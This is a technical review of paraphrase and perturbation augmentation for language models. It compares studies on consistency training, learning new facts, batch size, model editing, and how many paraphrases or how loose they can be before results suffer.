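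In *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning* (AAAI 2025), Bai, Li and colleagues deliberately damage instructions, for example by changing "give the correct answer" to "give the forty answer". They then disturb the model's numerical representation of the text in a direction that makes the right answer less likely. The loss adds the error under this disturbance to the usual error, so both terms reward the reference answer.

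The best of six kinds of damage improved scores by 0.2 to 3.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model and task. The average score fell when the damage affected more than about 30% of an instruction's length. No comparison used damaged instructions without the disturbance, so the results don't show which of the two helped. Bai and colleagues also measured only task scores, not how much answers varied with wording.

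Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing needs no written paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) first examined 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. Paraphrases that led to the worst responses tended to be further from the original request in the model's internal states, although the correlation was modest (0.36).

Their method therefore adds a disturbance to those states to simulate a difficult paraphrase. An inner loop maximizes the disturbance while keeping the change in the loss on the reference response within a limit. An outer loop then trains the model to produce that response despite the disturbance.

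Fu and Barez used a judge model to compare each response with GPT-4's response to the original request. The worst-case win rate, which takes the worst result across the paraphrases of each request, was 0.5 to 4 points higher than with fine-tuning without paraphrases. This comparison doesn't show an advantage over ordinary augmentation.

### When the two texts mean different things

All of these methods assume that the right answer stays the same when a question is reworded. If it changes, as with the earlier pair "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?" and "Which gas in the air do people need most?", plain augmentation trains the model on one wrong answer.

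A consistency loss can also weaken a correct answer. Suppose the model gives "nitrogen" a probability of 0.9 on the original question and 0.1 on the second, with the rest on "oxygen". The two questions have different correct answers and the model favors the right one each time, but the JS divergence is still 0.37. The model can reduce that penalty by lowering the probability of nitrogen on the original question.

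Qiang and colleagues present as a success an example in which the paraphrase may change the meaning. They reworded "create an alarm for today at ten am" as "set a reminder for today at ten am", which passed their similarity threshold of 0.85. Before PPCL, their model treated the reminder as a calendar entry. After PPCL, it set an alarm. If an assistant offers both alarms and calendar entries, the calendar entry may be the better response.

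Some pairs differ in literal meaning on purpose. The same study changes "give me more lite" to "give mi moore lite" to imitate a speech recogniser's mistake. The speaker still wants more light, so the original label is right.

Random edits like EDA's are riskier. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a small classifier on examples with swapped, deleted or repeated words, using a consistency loss. On one set of voice commands, accuracy went from 91.6% to 90.9%, a change within the noise. On a second dataset, consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. The researchers suspect that some damaged examples were misleading, but they added the examples and the loss together, so either could have caused the drop.

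In the two-stage method, if a paraphrase changes an instruction's meaning, a good answer to it can become a bad example, because the model still compares that answer with the original reference. Zhao and colleagues found that 93% to 95% of their paraphrases were accurate. Even at 95%, a task with ten paraphrased instructions would have about a 40% chance of including at least one inaccurate paraphrase, if errors were independent.

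When two instructions are wrongly paired as paraphrases, CoIN makes the model's internal states for them more similar. Its contrasting examples can't correct this, because they change the input and answer but keep the instruction. The model therefore never has to distinguish between similar instructions with different meanings.

Bai and colleagues start with a weaker disturbance when the instructions are more distorted. But they average distortion over the whole dataset, so a single badly distorted instruction is treated almost the same as any other. The usual loss on that instruction also keeps its full weight.

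Latent paraphrasing avoids faulty written paraphrases but doesn't check meaning directly, because it limits only the loss on the reference response. In a long response, each word is often easy to predict from the words before it, so the loss may rise only slightly even if the disturbance changes the request's meaning. The model would then learn to give the old response to what is effectively a different request.

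## Do paraphrases help a model learn new facts?

Paraphrases often help a model learn facts it has never seen, mainly when it would otherwise read the same text many times in small batches. Putting a fact in a new context seems to help more than changing its words. In the experiment most often cited in favour of paraphrasing, most of the gain appeared only when the sentences were also reordered.

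The studies use two kinds of training. In *continued pretraining*, a model learns to predict each next word in documents, as it did in its original training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it trains on prompts and answers, as in the earlier sections. Some researchers call continued pretraining on a small set of documents "unsupervised fine-tuning", or just fine-tuning.

### Why a model can recite a fact but not use it

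A model learns a document by predicting each word from the words before it. One invented biography in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) gives Anya Briar Forger's birth date, home town, university and subject, and then her employer, Meta Platforms. When the model predicts the employer, it has already read the earlier details, so it can reduce its error just as well by associating "Meta Platforms" with those details as with her name. The question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains only her name, so the model may fail to answer it even if it can recite the whole biography.

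Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with six facts about each. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and asked about the other half. The table gives the results for a model with 124 million weights:

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of sentences | 41% |
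| One wording, five orders of sentences | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model did best on birth dates (33%), which came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large still failed after training on each biography 1,350 times.

Rewording alone reached only 41%, and reordering alone did better, although later papers sometimes credit paraphrasing with the whole rise from 9.7% to 96.6%. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and then the name is the only clue the model can use.

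Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by training a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's internal state before the biography had given any of the six facts. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing. Five wordings that gave the facts in the same order raised its accuracy to only 5.5%. Accuracy reached almost 100% when the order varied too, and 98% when the order stayed fixed but every sentence repeated the person's full name instead of using "she".

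Rewording some people's biographies also improved answers about people with only one biography, so a developer may not need to reword everything. Adding questions about half the people to the original training data also helped. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, after training on only one biography of each person.

### Conflicting results with existing models

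Most developers start with a model that has already read a large part of the web. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, used continued pretraining to teach three such models about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after their training data ended. The text came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each passage. The test had 910 questions with four options each:

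| Model | No training | Original text | Original text and paraphrases | No training, passage supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Accuracy rose steadily as the number of paraphrases grew to ten. But with ten paraphrases, each pass through the data included eleven versions of a passage. No control repeated the original passages as often, so some of the gain may come from extra exposure to the same facts. Using a search system to find relevant passages and add them to the question (last column) worked far better than any of the training.

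In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found no lasting advantage for paraphrases. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights, and inserted invented passages into its ordinary training text. The model saw each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or newly paraphrased each time. They then tracked the probability the model gave to key phrases.

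Exact repetition produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even when the test reworded the sentence. But the model usually forgot those gains faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had reached a similar level. Each time the interval since the last exposure doubled, the model lost a roughly constant share of the gain. On reworded sentences, the rate of loss was 0.25 with exact repetition and 0.23 with paraphrases. In a version of OLMo that had trained for longer, it was 0.21 with both.

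### How batch size may explain the conflict

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, argue that paraphrases help when batches are small and that large batches make them unnecessary. A batch is the set of texts that a model processes before each weight update. They continued pretraining OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights on 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that the models had not seen. Test items required the model either to give a fact stated in a document or to infer something from one or more stated facts.

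For the batch-size experiment, they added six of the documents to every batch and filled the rest with general web text. In batches of 64, repeating the originals improved the 7B model's inferences for about 20 exposures, after which its performance fell sharply as it overfitted. With nine paraphrases of each document (K = 9), it kept improving for about 40 exposures, by which point it had seen each of the ten versions only about four times. Paraphrases helped only the models with 7 billion weights or more and were slightly harmful at 1 billion.

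Each update follows the average over the whole batch. A document that fills two of 64 places contributes about 3% of that average, but less than 1% if it fills two of 256. The general text in the batch also limits overfitting, because each update has to fit that text too. In batches of 256, models trained on repeated originals did nearly as well at inference as those trained on paraphrases. Large batches and paraphrases both prevent overfitting, so a developer who already uses one gains little from adding the other.

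The results for stated facts were different. In small batches, paraphrases again helped models of 7 billion weights or more. In batches of 256, exact repetition worked better for the 7B and 13B models. Lee and colleagues suspect that the general text outweighs the paraphrases' effect on the model. Exact repeats may be less affected because each one changes the weights in nearly the same way, whereas paraphrases spread the effect over several wordings. This explanation fits Chang and colleagues' finding that exact repetition produced larger immediate gains.

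The earlier studies mostly fit the same pattern:

| Study | Training | Batch size | Effect of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Pretraining from scratch | 96 | Gain, much larger with reordering |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 64 | Gain |
| Lee and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 64 | Gain at 7B and above |
| Lee and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 256 | Little gain in inference, worse recall of facts at 7B and 13B |
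| Chang and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 2,048 | Similar final level |

Batch size is a plausible explanation but probably not the only one. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only on biographies, without general text, and their model improved greatly although it had far fewer than a billion weights. Chang and colleagues showed each passage only ten times, and even in Lee and colleagues' small batches, exact repetition was still helping after ten showings. Lee and colleagues overstate Chang and colleagues' result when they describe it as worse factual learning from paraphrases, because paraphrasing and exact repetition ended at a similar level.

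### Rewording compared with re-explaining

A paraphrase of "Nitrogen makes up 78% of dry air" might be "Dry air is 78% nitrogen". A textbook version might instead explain that about 78 of every 100 molecules in dry air are nitrogen and about 21 are oxygen. Lee and colleagues call such a version an *auxiliary view*. They had GPT-5-mini turn each document into textbook chapters, blog posts, and questions with answers.

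They then compared these views with paraphrases at a matched token budget, which means that every model read the same amount of text about the documents. A model trained on the views therefore saw the originals less often or not at all. The table gives multiple-choice results for the 7B model after 100 training steps, with a batch size of 1,024 and OLMo-2's original training settings:

| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences |
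|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, nine paraphrases and views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here, while the views helped with both kinds of question. The improvement was modest, and even the best version of the model still got most questions about stated facts wrong. In the main experiments, the views gave the 1B model little advantage, but their benefit grew with model size from 7B upwards. Adding views to paraphrases also raised the multiple-choice scores of five other models by 1.2 to 3.3 points on stated facts and 0.3 to 5.9 points on inferences.

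The originals were still useful for learning exact wording. On a test of completing sentences with phrases from the document, a model trained on views alone gave the right phrase about a seventh of the probability that a model trained on the originals did. A developer who needs exact names or legal terms should therefore keep the source text in the training data.

The views did better even though they contained the exact answer phrase for 33% of the test items on stated facts, compared with 70% for the originals. They also provided less distinct text, at about 1.6 million tokens compared with about 2.2 million for the originals plus nine paraphrases, based on the average lengths that Lee and colleagues report.

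Results also depended little on how much the model that wrote the views (the generator) knew about the subjects. Lee and colleagues tried eleven generator settings, and the trained model's accuracy on stated facts ranged from 38.5% to 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. The best result came from the generator that knew least about the subjects. Generators that wrote more text tended to produce better results, so a developer may gain more by asking for longer explanations, or more of them, than by paying for a stronger model.

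But the experiment doesn't show that explanation made the difference. GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases paragraph by paragraph, so each fact stayed in the same place in its document, whereas the views both explained facts and moved them into new surroundings. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, new surroundings produced a large gain without any explanation. Paraphrases with their paragraphs shuffled would have been a useful comparison.

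Results from large-scale training are more mixed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion weights, whose developers rewrote encyclopedia articles and other factual sources in several styles, including that of an old chronicle. In longer pretraining runs, this did not bring the expected gains, and some of those runs scored lower than shorter ones. Rewriting a wider range of factual web pages then raised the score on one test by about 3 points in a short run. The paper attributes most of the final model's improvement on factual questions to augmentation and better collection of source documents.

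### Fine-tuning on separate facts

A developer can also extract the facts from a document and teach them through supervised fine-tuning. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Instruct*, had a language model list the people, companies and other entities in each document and every fact about them. The model rewrote each fact to name its subject, removed duplicates and wrote five paraphrases of each remaining fact. A program then paired each version with a request such as "Tell me a fact about [company]."

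In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered 690 open questions about 23 invented companies. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases, but the gains began to level off at about three per fact. The experiment had no control trained on exact duplicates, so the early gains may again come partly from repetition.

The number of paraphrases mattered less than the form of the training data. The table compares this method with three kinds of continued pretraining, each followed by ordinary instruction training:

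| Training data | Invented companies | Little-known facts from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Original documents | 4.2% | 40.5% |
| 100 rewordings of each document | 17.7% | 49.2% |
| New text about combinations of entities | 53.5% | 73.4% |
| Separate facts with paraphrases | 81.8% | 76.8% |

One hundred rewordings of a whole document did much worse than a few rewordings of each fact. The separate facts include their subject's name every time, which also helped greatly in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. They also use the same question-and-answer form as the test. Either difference could account for much of the gap, and the study doesn't separate their effects. The new text about combinations of entities also puts facts in different contexts, so its advantage over plain rewording is consistent with the results for auxiliary views.

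### Learned noise instead of paraphrases

Writing paraphrases of every new document costs time and money. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Paraphrasing*, developed a method called LaPael that imitates the effect of paraphrases inside the model. A small network in each of a few early layers changes the internal state h of each word as follows:

h′ = h ∘ [(1 − m) + m·z]

Here z is a random vector that depends on h, m is a number between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. When m is 0, the state stays the same. Training keeps m close to 0 for names, because noise on "United States" could make it unclear which country a sentence is about.

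Kang and colleagues train the small networks on sentences that have real paraphrases. They measure how the model's internal states vary across the paraphrases, then adjust the noise until it produces similar variation from the original sentence alone. LaPael's noise resembles ordinary rewording, whereas Fu and Barez's method in the previous section searches for difficult disturbances. Once trained, the networks also work on documents about other subjects.

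Kang and colleagues then trained Vicuna 7B on new documents with the noise switched on. They call this fine-tuning, but the model learns to predict every word of the documents, as in continued pretraining. In their main test, each document is a single sentence that states the answer to one question. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one on three sets of questions:

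| Training | SQuAD | StreamingQA | ArchivalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| Original sentences | 66.3% | 82.1% | 62.6% |
| Original sentences and paraphrases | 68.5% | 85.5% | 64.9% |
| Original sentences with LaPael | 72.5% | 84.5% | 68.4% |

LaPael beat paraphrases on two of the three sets, and using both worked even better. LaPael still needs some paraphrases to train its noise networks, but 50 practice sentences were enough to get most of the benefit.

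Scores were much lower on ordinary documents. On questions about events in mid-2024, exact matches rose from 1.7% to 11.0% with plain training and to 15.3% with LaPael. The published results for ordinary documents don't include training on paraphrases, so it's unclear whether LaPael would still outperform it. Kang and colleagues also found LaPael less effective than supplying relevant documents with the question.

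### Changing individual facts

Model editing aims to change particular facts that a model has learned. After an edit, the model should give the new answer however the question is worded and keep its old answers about other facts. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) used supervised fine-tuning to teach 10,000 deliberately false statements to GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. One such statement was that Nintendo makes the program TextEdit.

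| Training data | New answer preferred on reworded prompts | Old answer kept for related facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Edits | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| Edits and 15 "paraphrases" of each | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| Edits, "paraphrases" and 20 random facts for each | 93.6% | 72.0% |

The augmentation made the edits carry over to new wordings, but it barely repaired the damage to related facts. After learning that Nintendo makes TextEdit, for example, a model might also name Nintendo as the maker of other Apple products. Adding random facts from the same dataset prevented much of this damage, because they showed the model answers that should not change to "Nintendo".

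Gangadhar and Stratos made these "paraphrases" by putting a few random words generated by GPT-J in front of the unchanged statement, as in "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". The gain of 30 points on reworded prompts therefore came from varying the text before the fact rather than rewording the fact itself.

Unnatural text of this kind can also damage a model's writing. In *Better Call SAUL* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the same augmentation raised the overall editing score on these false statements from 62.4 to 70.7. But a fluency score based on the variety of word sequences fell from 452 to 191, compared with 622 before any editing. After training with both the augmentation and random facts, one model completed a sentence about a railway line with "Melbourne Melbourne Melbourne". The damage isn't inevitable, since fluency rose from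 560 to 607 on another set of edits. Wang and colleagues got a better editing score, 87.7, and a fluency of 601 by leaving out the "paraphrases" and adding a random true sentence after each edited fact.

*User as Engram* (2026), which stores personal facts about a user as small changes to a model, tested real rewordings in a small experiment with four facts. With each fact stored under one phrasing, the model answered correctly for 10 of 20 other phrasings, mostly those that ended in the same words as the stored one. Storing each fact under all five of its test phrasings raised this to 20 of 20, but those phrasings were then no longer held out. With so few facts, the experiment mainly shows that an edit can depend on the last few words of a phrasing.

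## How many paraphrases are too many, and how loose is too loose?

No fixed number of paraphrases is too many. In one set of experiments, ten per example usually gave the worst results. In another, a hundred per example did about as well as exact duplicates with one model and better with a second. These comparisons often vary training length and paraphrase quality along with the number of paraphrases. Loose paraphrases do harm mainly when the answer attached to them no longer fits, which happens sooner on some tasks than others.

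### How wrong copies add up

A simple calculation shows why the number matters less than it might seem. (The figures are illustrations, not measurements.) Suppose the original examples are all correct, but a share e of the paraphrases have an answer that no longer fits. Each original comes with K paraphrases, so on average Ke out of every 1 + K training examples are wrong. The wrong share of the training set is therefore

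Ke / (1 + K)

This share rises with K but never exceeds e. If 5% of paraphrases are wrong, 4.5% of the training set is wrong with nine paraphrases per original, and just under 5% is wrong with a thousand.

The share of originals with at least one wrong paraphrase grows much faster. If errors are independent, it is 1 − (1 − e)^K, or 37% for e = 5% and K = 9, though most of those originals have only one wrong paraphrase out of nine.

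Errors can also cluster. If a generator misreads 5% of the questions and repeats each mistake in all nine paraphrases, the training set is again 4.5% wrong, but the wrong copies of each misread question outnumber the original nine to one. Checking one paraphrase per question would show an error rate of about 5% whether the errors were clustered or scattered, so a developer would need to check several paraphrases of the same question to tell which.

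The number matters more if later paraphrases are worse than earlier ones. Suppose the first paraphrase is wrong 1% of the time, the second 3%, and so on up to 17% for the ninth. The last column of this table shows the result:

| K | Wrong share of training set, 5% errors throughout | Originals with a wrong paraphrase, 5% errors throughout | Wrong share of training set, errors rising from 1% to 17% |
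|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 14% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 23% | 4.2% |
| 9 | 4.5% | 37% | 8.1% |

With steady errors, going from five paraphrases to nine hardly changes the wrong share. With rising errors, it nearly doubles it.

There is little evidence on how often errors rise like this. Chen and colleagues compared sets with 5, 10, 15 and 20 versions of each ocean question. For the larger sets, GPT-4 wrote the versions in several rounds, with the earlier ones included in the prompt to avoid repetition. As the sets grew, word overlap with the original stayed about the same and the similarity score tended to rise, so the later versions don't seem to have changed the subject. However, a similarity score can miss a small change that makes an answer wrong.

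### How far can a paraphrase stray?

Chen and colleagues also directly tested how loose paraphrases can be. They expanded 100 short-answer training questions to 30 versions each and built a separate training set for each of three bands of similarity to the original question: 12.5–37.5%, 37.5–62.5% and 62.5–87.5%. They measured similarity with a cross-encoder, a model that reads two sentences together and rates how similar they are. They compared these sets with the exact duplicates described earlier and with a set of unrelated quiz questions.

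On 50 new questions, the models trained on the middle and upper bands did best, with high average scores and the least variation between questions. The model trained on the lowest band resembled the one trained on exact duplicates, and both did very badly on a few questions. The model trained on quiz questions did worst. The general pattern held in a second test that also included reworded questions.

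These results are a weak basis for a general rule. They rest on only fifty questions, and the researchers scored each answer on its similarity to the reference answer, not its correctness. The main comparison also used only the questions' original wording, so it measured how well the model handled new questions about the subject more than how well it handled new phrasing.

The experiment also provides little evidence about paraphrases that keep the original answer. GPT-4 wrote a new answer for each new question, so even a very loose variation could be a correct training pair. If the researchers had kept the original answers, the lowest band would probably have contained many wrong pairs and might have done worse than duplicates.

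Wei and Zou's 2019 work on EDA tested much rougher changes, using random word edits and varying the share of words each edit changed from 5% to 50%. Changing about a tenth of the words generally helped their classifiers. At higher settings, swapping words helped less, and replacing or deleting up to half the words lowered accuracy. The setting mattered less for inserting synonyms, possibly because insertion keeps the original words in order.

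Obadinma, Guo and Zhu (2023), in *Effectiveness of Data Augmentation for Parameter Efficient Tuning with Limited Data*, applied the same edits to pre-trained models. In their heaviest version, each of the four edits could change up to half of a sentence. Here is the accuracy of RoBERTa-large with all its weights trained:

| Task | No augmentation | Edits to 5% of words | Edits to up to 50% of words |
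|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 88.2% | 85.0% | 77.6% |
| Which option is the cause or effect? (COPA) | 94.6% | 90.2% | 84.6% |
| Is the sentence positive or negative? (SST-2) | 96.4% | 94.6% | 95.5% |

RTE is the cleanest comparison of light and heavy editing because both augmented sets had eight edited copies of each original. On COPA and SST-2, the lightly edited sets had 16 copies and the heavily edited sets had eight. Heavy editing lowered accuracy by about ten points on RTE and COPA but by about one point on SST-2, where one point is roughly one test sentence.

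This is probably because a negative review is often still recognisably negative after scrambling, whereas deleting "not" from a statement can reverse what follows from it.

Heavier editing didn't always do more harm. The smaller BERT model scored 73.5% on RTE without augmentation, 67.4% with light edits and 67.7% with heavy ones. Heavy edits lowered RoBERTa's RTE score much more with prefix tuning, a method related to the soft prompts described earlier, than with full fine-tuning. With prefix tuning, the score fell from 87.9% to 70.6%.

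Fluent text could also lower accuracy. Obadinma and colleagues back-translated the first sentence of each RTE pair through four languages, and the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa then scored 85.4%, almost the same as with light random edits. They did not check how many labels were now wrong, so either changes in meaning or the extra copies could explain the loss.

A developer can also give loose copies less weight instead of discarding them. Obadinma and colleagues weighted each training example by its similarity to the original and added a loss that groups examples with the same label. With prefix tuning and light edits, these two changes raised BERT's score on RTE from 68.8% to 72.0%, above the 69.4% it reached without augmentation. They raised RoBERTa's score only from 84.6% to 85.1%, below the 87.9% it reached without augmentation. The researchers introduced both changes together, so we can't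 tell from these results how much the weighting helped.

### Why ten did worse than two

In *Fighting Randomness with Randomness*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2024) tested 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 paraphrases per example. They used three small models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), four fine-tuning methods and seven classification datasets of 1,000 training examples each. GPT-3.5 wrote a list of ten paraphrases for every example, and the tests with fewer paraphrases used the first 1, 2, 3 or 5 from that list.

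In most cases, scores were highest with one or two paraphrases per example, then gradually fell to their lowest with ten, though in some cases ten did no harm. Even the best scores were only slightly above the baseline. When all of BERT's weights were trained, adding one paraphrase per example raised the average score over 20 runs by 0.07 to 0.45 points, depending on the dataset. Adding two lowered scores on three of the seven datasets below those without augmentation.

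Pecher and colleagues suggest that the later rewordings in the list may have used more obscure words, or that the models may have overfitted to many similar examples. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because raising K both increased the number of rewordings and brought in later ones.

The length of training is another possible cause. The models made 12 passes through the augmented data and 10 through the original data. With K = 10, they therefore saw some version of each example 132 times instead of 10, and their weights received 13.2 times as many updates. No model was trained on exact copies for comparison, so the same number of updates without paraphrases might have done just as much harm.

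Wrong labels are a less convincing explanation for the whole decline. One of the seven datasets, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. When GPT-3.5 reworded the ungrammatical sentences, it accidentally made about 10% of them grammatical, and Pecher and colleagues left these in the training data with the wrong label. Half the originals were ungrammatical, so if the paraphrases of the other half were all labeled correctly, about 5% of all paraphrases were mislabeled. With one paraphrase per example, that is 2.5% of the training set.

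CoLA nevertheless tended to gain more from augmentation than the other datasets. The benefit of extra examples can therefore outweigh the harm from a few percent of wrong labels, at least with one or two paraphrases. CoLA is also an unusual case of drift because its labels record whether a sentence is grammatical. A paraphrase that changes the meaning can still have the right label, but one that corrects a grammatical error makes the label wrong, even if it preserves the meaning.

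Augmentation had worse results on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. It significantly lowered scores with UniPELT, a fine-tuning method that combines LoRA with two other kinds of small trainable parts, and it made results less stable with every method. GPT-3.5 reworded both sentences in each pair, and Pecher and colleagues suspect that it sometimes made them so different that a pair labelled as equivalent no longer was.

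### Three paraphrases or a hundred of the same patents

In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) report a sharper decline. They trained models to assign up to 64 labels to patents for assistive technology, such as wheelchairs and hearing aids. Their smallest training set had 165 patents. They reworded each one at three randomness settings, kept about 400 paraphrases after filtering, and then trained on different shares of these.

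The BERT-for-Patents model reached an F1 score of 0.136 with 10% of the paraphrases, but 0.000 with all of them. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds, so a score of zero means it found none. Yousefiramandi and Cooney conclude that paraphrasing exhausts the variety in 165 documents.

Their other results don't support that conclusion. This table gives F1 scores for BERT-for-Patents and for ModernBERT, a newer general-purpose model, with different additions to the same 165 patents:

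| Added to the 165 patents | Training examples | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 165 | 0.120 | 0.314 |
| Up to three paraphrases of each | 554–600 | 0.000 | 0.323–0.347 |
| One back-translation of each | 330 | 0.182 | 0.371 |
| Four copies of each with random word edits | 825 | 0.354 | 0.392 |
| A hundred rephrasings of each | 16,633 | 0.673 | 0.505 |
| Exact duplicates | 22,630 | 0.678 | 0.354 |
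| New texts written to fit the labels | 22,630 | 0.702 | 0.622 |

Increasing the number of rephrasings from three to a hundred raised BERT-for-Patents to 0.673, so rewording the same few documents was not harmful in itself. Exact duplicates, which add no variety, raised it to 0.678. Most of the improvement therefore came from training for longer on the same content.

The models processed 16 examples per update. Ten passes through the patents and their paraphrases gave at most about 380 updates, while a single pass through the duplicates gave more than 1,400. The paraphrase-trained model probably had not trained long enough to learn the task. Few of the 64 labels apply to any one patent, so early in training a model can reduce its error by rejecting every label, which would produce an F1 of zero.

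Short training doesn't explain everything. Adding paraphrases increased the number of updates, which should have raised the score at least slightly above 0.136. Scores this low are unstable. With 781 patents and no augmentation, five runs of the same model scored from 0.000 to 0.532. But with 165 patents, all seven ways of generating paraphrases gave a score of zero, which is unlikely to be chance.

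A third model provides better evidence of harm. Llama 3.2 1B, which writes out the labels as text, scored 0.266 when trained on the 165 patents alone and between 0.177 and 0.218 in the seven cases with paraphrases, even though the paraphrases gave it more updates. Yousefiramandi and Cooney report no duplicate control for this model, so the drop could come from the rewording or from repeating so few patents.

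ModernBERT gained slightly from the same small number of paraphrases that left BERT-for-Patents at zero. It scored 0.505 with a hundred rephrasings and 0.354 with exact duplicates, which suggests that new wording itself helps. However, the duplicate score may be too low, because a numerical fault affected some ModernBERT runs. In the experiment that included the duplicates, correcting the fault raised another score from 0.183 to about 0.274.

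Paraphrases did well once there were more originals. With 781 patents, they raised BERT-for-Patents from an average of 0.239 to between 0.754 and 0.763, ModernBERT from 0.546 to at least 0.637, and Llama from 0.457 to at least 0.505. There was no duplicate control at this size, but random word edits brought BERT-for-Patents to 0.750, so much of its gain may again come from extra training. With all 9,566 patents, BERT-for-Patents reached at best 0.883 with paraphrases, compared with 0.876 without augmentation.

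A second dataset, of scientific abstracts with 336 possible labels, showed no collapse. Paraphrases raised ModernBERT's score from 0.309 to about 0.46 with 652 abstracts, and from 0.473 to about 0.49 with 1,630.

How loose the added texts should be also depended on the number of originals. Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured how far paraphrases and newly written texts lay from real patents in an embedding space, then compared this distance with the improvement in F1. With 165 patents, the correlation was +0.95, but this mostly reflects quantity, because the newly written texts were both more distant and 50 to 70 times as numerous. The correlation was −0.50 with 781 patents and −0.73 with 1,409, so closer texts tended to help more. With the full set, it was close to zero.

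### Paraphrases inside the prompt

A good paraphrase can also cause harm if it is in the wrong position. In *in-context fine-tuning*, each training prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new input. This is meant to teach the model to use new examples in later prompts without further training. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied how similar the solved examples should be to the new input, mainly in translation.

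One experiment added a paraphrase of every training input, with its correct output, to the pool of solved examples, then filled each prompt with the most similar examples from the pool. Every training prompt therefore contained a reworded copy of the input together with its answer. The trained model did well when a test prompt contained a close match, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it didn't. During training, the model could get the answers right by copying from the prompt, without learning to translate.

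Malu and colleagues did not measure copying in that experiment, but elsewhere they found more of it in models trained with the most similar real examples, without added paraphrases, than in models trained with a mixture of similar and unrelated examples. One of the copying models was asked to translate a sentence about side effects in clinical trials into Lithuanian, but returned the translation of another sentence in its prompt, about the amount of lactose in a tablet.

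The same kind of paraphrase was useful when it appeared in a small share of training prompts. In their recommended method, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the input into about 10% of training prompts and mostly used random or naturally similar examples in the rest. This model did well whether or not the test prompt contained a close match. Leaving out the paraphrases lowered its accuracy on test prompts with very similar examples. Results were stable when the researchers varied the share from 10% to 50% or used other paraphrasing models.

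Ordinary paraphrase augmentation doesn't create this shortcut, because the two wordings are in separate training examples and the model can't see one answer while it produces the other.

### Drift, odd wording or repetition?

Meaning drift best explains the losses on RTE, where changing one word can change the correct label. It is a less convincing explanation for the decline that Pecher and colleagues found with ten paraphrases. Several of their datasets involve identifying the topic of a text or the purpose of a command. When Cegin and colleagues checked lists of five paraphrases for such tasks by hand, they found no changes in meaning. The sixth to tenth paraphrases could still be worse, but nobody checked them in these experiments.

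Unnatural wording seems fairly harmless if the label remains correct, as the scrambled sentences in SST-2 suggest. It could still matter for Pecher and colleagues' models, because one or two paraphrases improved BERT by less than half a point, and a small loss from odd vocabulary would cancel that gain.

Redundancy can help or harm, depending on how much training the model has already had. Exact duplicates helped BERT-for-Patents, which had barely begun to learn, but caused overfitting in the ocean study. Repetition helps until the model has learned what it can from the content. After that, it mainly teaches accidental details of the examples. New wording can delay that point. In Lee and colleagues' fact-learning experiments, it did so in small batches but made little difference to inference in large ones.

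A limit on the number of paraphrases per original doesn't transfer between tasks. One or two worked best for most of Pecher and colleagues' small classifiers, the gains levelled off at about three for facts about invented companies, and BERT-for-Patents did far better with a hundred than with three. These studies also differ in the number of originals, the model, the length of training and the source of the paraphrases, any of which could change the limit.

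Similarity thresholds don't transfer easily either. The better bands in Chen and colleagues' work had a lower limit of 37.5%, but that figure comes from one cross-encoder and from questions that came with their own new answers. A task with fixed labels might need much closer paraphrases.

To find a limit for a new task, a developer has to compare several values of K (the number of paraphrases per example) with the same total number of updates, and include a control that repeats the original wording instead of paraphrasing it. Drawing the paraphrases at random from one large pool would also keep their average quality the same at every K, so a lower score at high K could not come from adding the worst paraphrases at the end of a ranked list.

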